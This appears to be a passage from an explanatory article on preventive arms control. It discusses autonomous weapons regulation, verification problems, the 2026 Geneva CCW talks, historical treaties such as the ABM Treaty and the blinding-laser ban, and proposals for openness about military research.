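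Binding rules could go as far as a ban. By November 2018, 28 states had called for one, most of them small and with little arms industry. States could also agree on narrower rules that set minimum standards for image recognition, keep autonomous weapons away from towns and schools, require that an operator can still call off an attack at a late stage, or treat fixed defensive guns differently from mobile weapons. Limiting where a weapon may operate would address civilian harm but do little to prevent a flash war at sea or in the air.

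The report lists several options for Germany, which could be combined. The government could keep working for a ban within the CCW, or negotiate outside it with a coalition of willing states, as the Ottawa process did for anti-personnel mines. It could also renounce autonomous weapons unilaterally, in a binding and verifiable form, and hope that others would follow. Grünwald and Kehl warn that China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, although mines are of limited use to strong armies. They think a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly help without the leading military powers.

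That judgement applies better to the dangers to stability than to the humanitarian ones. An arms race between the great powers continues if they stay outside the treaty. But a ban among the other states would still keep autonomous weapons out of those states' wars, and it could make using such weapons elsewhere less respectable.

### Verification

An autonomous drone can look the same as a remote-controlled one, so an inspector would have to read the control software to tell them apart. No armed force is likely to show that software to a foreign government, and one that did could install a different version after the inspector left. Grünwald and Kehl write that nobody knows how to verify such code on the weapon itself. Numerical limits also fail as long as states have not agreed on which weapons to count.

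Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would carry a tamper-proof black box that records encrypted operational data. If other states had good reason to doubt that an attack was lawful, investigators could examine the record afterwards without requiring the weapon's owner to reveal military secrets. Because they would be checking what happened in a particular attack, they would not need to establish in advance everything the software can do.

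Grünwald and Kehl consider a black box useful but insufficient. Arms control has to reassure states in peacetime about what others are developing and storing, but a black box provides evidence only after an attack. It also depends on the accused state handing over the record. The researchers would combine it with inspections, technical safeguards, open exchange of information and forensic investigation of suspicious incidents.

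Another way around the problem is to limit something inspectors can see. Under Neuneck's proposal to include drones in a European treaty, inspectors would count vehicles and would not need to know how each one chooses its targets. But such a treaty would also restrict remote-controlled drones, which many armed forces now regard as indispensable. It would work better for large aircraft than for small drones, which are easier to hide.

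### The talks in Geneva

CCW states can adopt binding agreements only by consensus. In early September 2026 a group of government experts met to settle a text. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that US and Russian resistance made agreement uncertain. The group did adopt a non-binding report, but Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for Lex International and favours a treaty, calls the adopted version heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

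The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. The United States and Russia again looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to Løvold, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published a statement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is far more than the 28 states that had asked for a ban in 2018, although a binding instrument could be much weaker than a ban.

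*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the talks ran past their Friday deadline. The supporters of a treaty then gave up one element after another. Løvold describes how the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding.

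CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) says the treaty's 128 parties pledged to develop new rules within two years, and names Israel as a third opponent alongside the United States and Russia. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the talks had failed to deliver binding rules. Both accounts are accurate, since the states have a timetable but any one of them can still block a treaty. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules must now seek them elsewhere. This is the coalition strategy in the TAB report, and it has the weakness that Grünwald and Kehl saw in it.

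Even a binding protocol might have done little to reduce the dangers to stability, because the drafts Løvold describes dealt mainly with clarifying and codifying humanitarian law. Grünwald and Kehl had already observed in 2020 that the CCW was a suitable place to discuss the law of war, but that states had found no forum for discussing how autonomous weapons affect arms races and crises.

Whether limits on autonomous weapons would still be preventive depends on the definition of autonomy. Under Heyns's definition, they would come decades too late for weapons such as Harpy. The TAB report describes autonomy more strictly, and by its description armed forces had no autonomous weapons to give up in 2020. That may no longer be true. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield,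 including AI that helps to select targets.

States can still act early against particular uses, such as autonomous vehicles that shadow nuclear-armed submarines, or automatic retaliation. Neuneck and Mutz's 2000 definition allows for this, because it includes bans on military operations as well as limits on research. A rule on weapons already in service would have to remove functions that armed forces have come to rely on, which is closer to disarmament. TAB warned in 2020 that the opportunity for regulation was shrinking as armed forces built autonomous functions into weapons of every kind. They can continue to do so during the two years that the Geneva agreement allows, in some cases by changing only the software.

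## Can weapons be limited before they exist? The record and the objections

States have occasionally limited weapons before their armed forces had them. Altmann lists treaties with preventive elements, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996. Most deal with weapons of mass destruction, and they apply at very different stages.

### What the treaties stopped

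The ban on blinding lasers is often cited as a success. In 1995, after years of work by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states added a protocol to the CCW that forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army was already testing portable laser weapons in the field, so the ban came after development but before such weapons were in general use. Petermann and colleagues thought the protocol's definition was narrow enough to evade and wanted some form of verification. But according to the political scientist Frank Sauer, blinding lasers had hardly any military value. If he is right, the protocol shows that states can agree early to give up a weapon they do not much want.

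The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies earlier, from development onward. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Defensive research, for example on vaccines, remains legal, but no clear line separates it from offensive research. The convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining, and negotiations on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001.

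The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, went furthest in restricting a technology that both superpowers wanted. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites each. It banned the development, testing and deployment of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. It did not restrict research, and it permitted modernisation and work at agreed test sites. The two governments used their own satellites and other technical means to check compliance, and had no access to each other's laboratories.

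These gaps mattered in the 1980s, when the treaty did not hinder research for President Reagan's space-based missile defence, and governments argued over which development work it allowed. But it gave the American Congress grounds to refuse money for component tests. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in 2002.

Test bans restrict a stage of development that weapons designers find hard to skip. The partial ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Müller, a peace researcher who commented on the TAB study, credits this ban and two later agreements with ending the development of warheads with very high explosive power. The agreements also made it harder to learn how nuclear explosions behave in the atmosphere and in space. However, the nuclear powers could still test underground, and China and France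 at first stayed out. In 1974 the superpowers limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, a ceiling so high that it hardly affected further development. The comprehensive ban of 1996 has never entered into force.

Petermann and colleagues found that most limits in the main treaties applied to possession and deployment. The treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa is unusual in forbidding research, in this case on nuclear explosives. They found no limits on research, development or testing for conventional weapons. They also report IFSH's suspicion that the big agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s owed less to arms control than to the Soviet Union's decision to leave the arms race.

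Altmann, who defends preventive arms control, concedes that these partial successes did not significantly slow the qualitative arms race during or after the Cold War. The treaties show that early limits are possible, but they are much weaker evidence that such limits can restrain military innovation as a whole.

### Nobody can foresee the military uses in time

Critics conclude that there is never a good moment to act, because an assessment can come too early to reveal the military uses or too late to redirect the project. Müller added in 1996 that military planners will not give up a project for the sake of arms control as long as they cannot fully assess its potential. Uncertainty may therefore make them more reluctant to give up a technology.

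Drones fit this pattern. Schoernig and Sauer, in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, write that international restrictions on military drones were impossible to introduce in the 2000s, when few countries used such drones. They estimate that more than 100 countries have since developed or bought them. Export rules allowed American companies to sell their best models only to the closest allies. China, which did not belong to the group of supplier states, sold its own drones worldwide, and Turkey built an industry after failing to obtain American drones.

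Petermann and colleagues reply that preventive arms control does not need exact forecasts, because researchers can describe several possible futures instead. This is an uncertain basis for decisions, but all early planning is uncertain. Governments already act against possible harm from nuclear energy, genetic engineering and medicines before they can be sure of it. In some fields, such as stealth and beam weapons, the military purpose is also fairly clear from the start.

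Governments can also decide in steps, because different stages need different controls. They can begin by asking for openness about research, restrict tests later and still limit numbers or uses after deployment. This answers the objection only in part, because a weapon gains supporters at each stage and later controls have to overcome them.

Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, is more sceptical. She works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and regards arms control as a way of managing competition. In her view, it should constrain the most destabilising applications of new technologies, not their development. For example, states could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. The promise would be hard to verify, but a state that broke it would have to expect a similar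 attack in return.

This approach requires less foresight because the dangerous use is already known. But it loses much of the benefit of prevention, since states would still build and pay for the weapons. They would also have to keep a promise about their use during a crisis, when they would be most tempted to break it.

### Limits would burden civilian research and industry

The TAB study concedes most of this objection's premises, including that nearly all civilian technologies have military relevance. Companies also compete internationally, so a country that restricts them may lose business to others. Petermann and colleagues use pattern recognition to illustrate the overlap between civilian and military work. A factory robot that identifies a part and a missile that identifies a tank can use the same basic algorithms. The missile must also cope with moving and camouflaged targets, but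 the researchers already expected civilian users to need similar abilities.

They answer that a ban on a whole technology should be the last resort. Altmann gave them three suggestions for narrower limits. States could ban mobile particle accelerators above a certain beam power, which would prevent particle-beam weapons but still allow large research accelerators, which do not move. They could restrict adaptive optics, which correct for distortions in the air, only if the optics have the cooling that powerful laser weapons need, so astronomers could keep using them. He also proposed banning nuclear fusion driven by lasers, which helps weapons scientists study hydrogen bombs, while allowing fusion driven by heavy ions. This ban would hinder civilian science more than the other two limits, since some physicists hope to generate electricity with laser fusion.

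The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that industry can tolerate some controls. Its inspectors may enter civilian as well as military plants that handle the relevant chemicals. Research remains free, but the ban covers any new warfare agent it produces. The ABM Treaty instead defined the systems it limited by their purpose. Rockets and radars counted as missile defence only if a state had built, deployed or tested them for that role, so the treaty did not affect spaceflight.

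All these solutions rely on something inspectors can measure or observe, such as beam power, a chemical or a test. They are much harder to apply to software, where civilian and military programs may differ only in how they are used.

### States will not give up an advantage

A state that leads in a technology expects to gain from an arms race. It would give up the most under a limit that treats all parties equally, and nobody can force it to accept one. In 1997 Petermann and colleagues saw little interest in joint limits among the large industrial states or the large developing countries, but more openness among medium-sized European states. Germany also had to consider allies that valued their technological superiority.

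In 2015, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler asked why states had created hardly any preventive arms control for cyber weapons and military robots, although the need seemed greater than ever. They used regime theory, the study of how states come to share rules and expectations in a particular field, and compared two situations from game theory. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state, with 3 as the best.

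| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| This state arms and the other does not | 3 | 3 |
| Neither state arms | 2 | 1 |
| Both states arm | 1 | 2 |
| The other state arms and this one does not | 0 | 0 |

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, a state does better by arming, whatever the other does. But in a prisoner's dilemma, both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. They can reach it if each answers restraint with restraint and arming with arming, and if weapons take long enough to develop that each has time to respond. In a deadlock, both states prefer the arms race, so better inspections would not help.

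According to Dickow and colleagues, the superpowers were in a deadlock over missile defence until the mid-1960s. Both were testing interceptors and expected to become safer by building them. Then a network of scientists and nuclear strategists persuaded the American government that a breakthrough in defence could weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and so undermine deterrence. American scientists passed the argument to Soviet colleagues, and it gained acceptance in Moscow. Once both governments preferred restraint, they were in a prisoner's dilemma and could negotiate.

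The United States and the Soviet Union still had to deal with the American lead in the technology. The Soviet Union was building new heavy missiles, which the United States wanted to limit, so they negotiated about defensive and offensive weapons together. The three researchers conclude that states can change their minds about what serves their security, and that this matters more than the technical details of a treaty. The same explanation applies to the treaty's end, when the American government changed its mind again.

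The case contradicts the claim that a leading state never accepts limits, but it is a single case and a favourable one. Altmann recalls that the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued in 1968 that missile defences could not protect a country from nuclear missiles and would lead both sides to build more of those missiles. A government that believed them had two reasons to stop building defences. By contrast, the superpowers kept multiple warheads, which were also dangerous but effective.

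### Cyber weapons and robots

Dickow and colleagues consider bans on specific information technologies hardly achievable. A cyberattack depends mainly on knowing an organisation's security gaps and careless routines. States can hardly forbid such knowledge, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. If some states gave it up anyway, a state that cheated would gain even more.

Verification would also fail. Spies and saboteurs break into computers with nearly the same tools, so the victim may not know for a long time which kind of attack it faces. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet proved beyond doubt that a particular state was behind an attack. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on each side being able to respond in kind, and a state cannot do that if it doesn't know who broke the agreement.

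The governments also wanted different things. The United States rejected bans on technical capabilities. Russia and China proposed to outlaw "information weapons", a term the researchers took to mean unwelcome content on the internet, such as criticism of the regime.

They therefore looked for rules on how states use the technology. One proposal, for which they cite Neuneck among others, would make attacks on critical infrastructure taboo. Ordinary spies and criminals have little to gain from exploring the controls of a power grid, so such an intrusion suggests military planning. Another rule would oblige each state to stop attacks from its own territory and help investigate them, which would reduce the need to prove who ordered an attack. States could also exchange military doctrines and set up emergency contacts, as Russia and the United States did in 2013.

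Even these rules might require a bargain. The researchers suggest that the United States could accept limits on its superior means of attack if Russia and China joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. They reject a deal in which Western states would accept censorship in return for concessions.

They were more hopeful about robots. States could score a weapon system on its armament, sensors, autonomous functions and human control, and ban it if it exceeded agreed thresholds, rather than ban a whole type of vehicle. Remote-controlled drones and simple autonomous machines could stay legal. Inspectors would still have trouble checking the software, but states could reserve the most intrusive inspections for armed systems.

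They saw the main obstacle as leading states' greater attention to the military benefits of robots than to the dangers of an arms race. They expected China's progress to help, because the United States gives up less by accepting a limit as its lead shrinks. So far this has not been enough, and in November 2026 the United States and Russia were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Limits become fairer as a rival catches up, but the leading state may also become convinced that it must hurry.

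### Secrecy and the TAB study's proposals

Independent researchers cannot assess a weapon they know nothing about, and armed forces conceal their most important projects. When Petermann and colleagues studied non-lethal weapons, they wrote that the debate easily turned into speculation without facts about the programmes. Müller pointed out to them that Russia and China ran some of their weapons research outside their defence ministries under harmless-sounding names.

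Even when a program is secret, however, outsiders can often use the laws of physics to calculate whether a beam or an interceptor could work, though not what the program does. Garwin and Bethe, for example, published their case against missile defence in the magazine *Scientific American*.

Some secrecy is also a political choice. In the 1990s anyone could read explanations of American spending on military research, while the German equivalents were open only to members of two parliamentary committees. The Antarctic Treaty requires much more openness. Its parties must disclose their research plans and may inspect each other's stations at any time. But it also bans military activity in Antarctica, so governments have few secrets to protect there.

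The TAB study collected proposals for more openness as options, not recommendations. The aim was to avoid new bureaucracies. The German defence ministry already had to examine the environmental effects of new equipment before procurement, and could examine the consequences for arms control at the same stage. The Foreign Office could review the results and report to parliament. Egon Bahr suggested a parliamentary commission that would discuss or approve every military research and procurement project above 20 million marks. The existing threshold for submitting projects to parliament was 50 million, and some projects stayed just below it.

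The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt made the most ambitious international proposal, a UN register of arms research. Governments would voluntarily submit short descriptions of all weapons research they funded above a certain size. Experts would look for dangerous trends, and states could question each other about inconsistencies. There would be no inspections at first, but a state that failed to report would lose access to the other states' information, and one that deceived them would be excluded.

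The register could help researchers notice a technology early, though a state could leave out its most sensitive projects. Earlier voluntary schemes had mixed results. About half of the UN's members, including the fourteen largest exporters of 1992, reported their arms imports and exports for 1992 and 1993. Only about thirty a year reported their military spending, which is closer to the information the research register would collect.

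The United Nations has no register of arms research. Altmann, reviewing the field in 2026, mentions neither a parliamentary commission like Bahr's nor an arms control test in German procurement. The study's call for more independent expertise has had some success. Altmann reports more work at peace research institutes and new professorships in physics and computer science. TAB has continued to study military technology, but only occasionally. Altmann counts 188 TAB work reports and lists five studies on military subjects.
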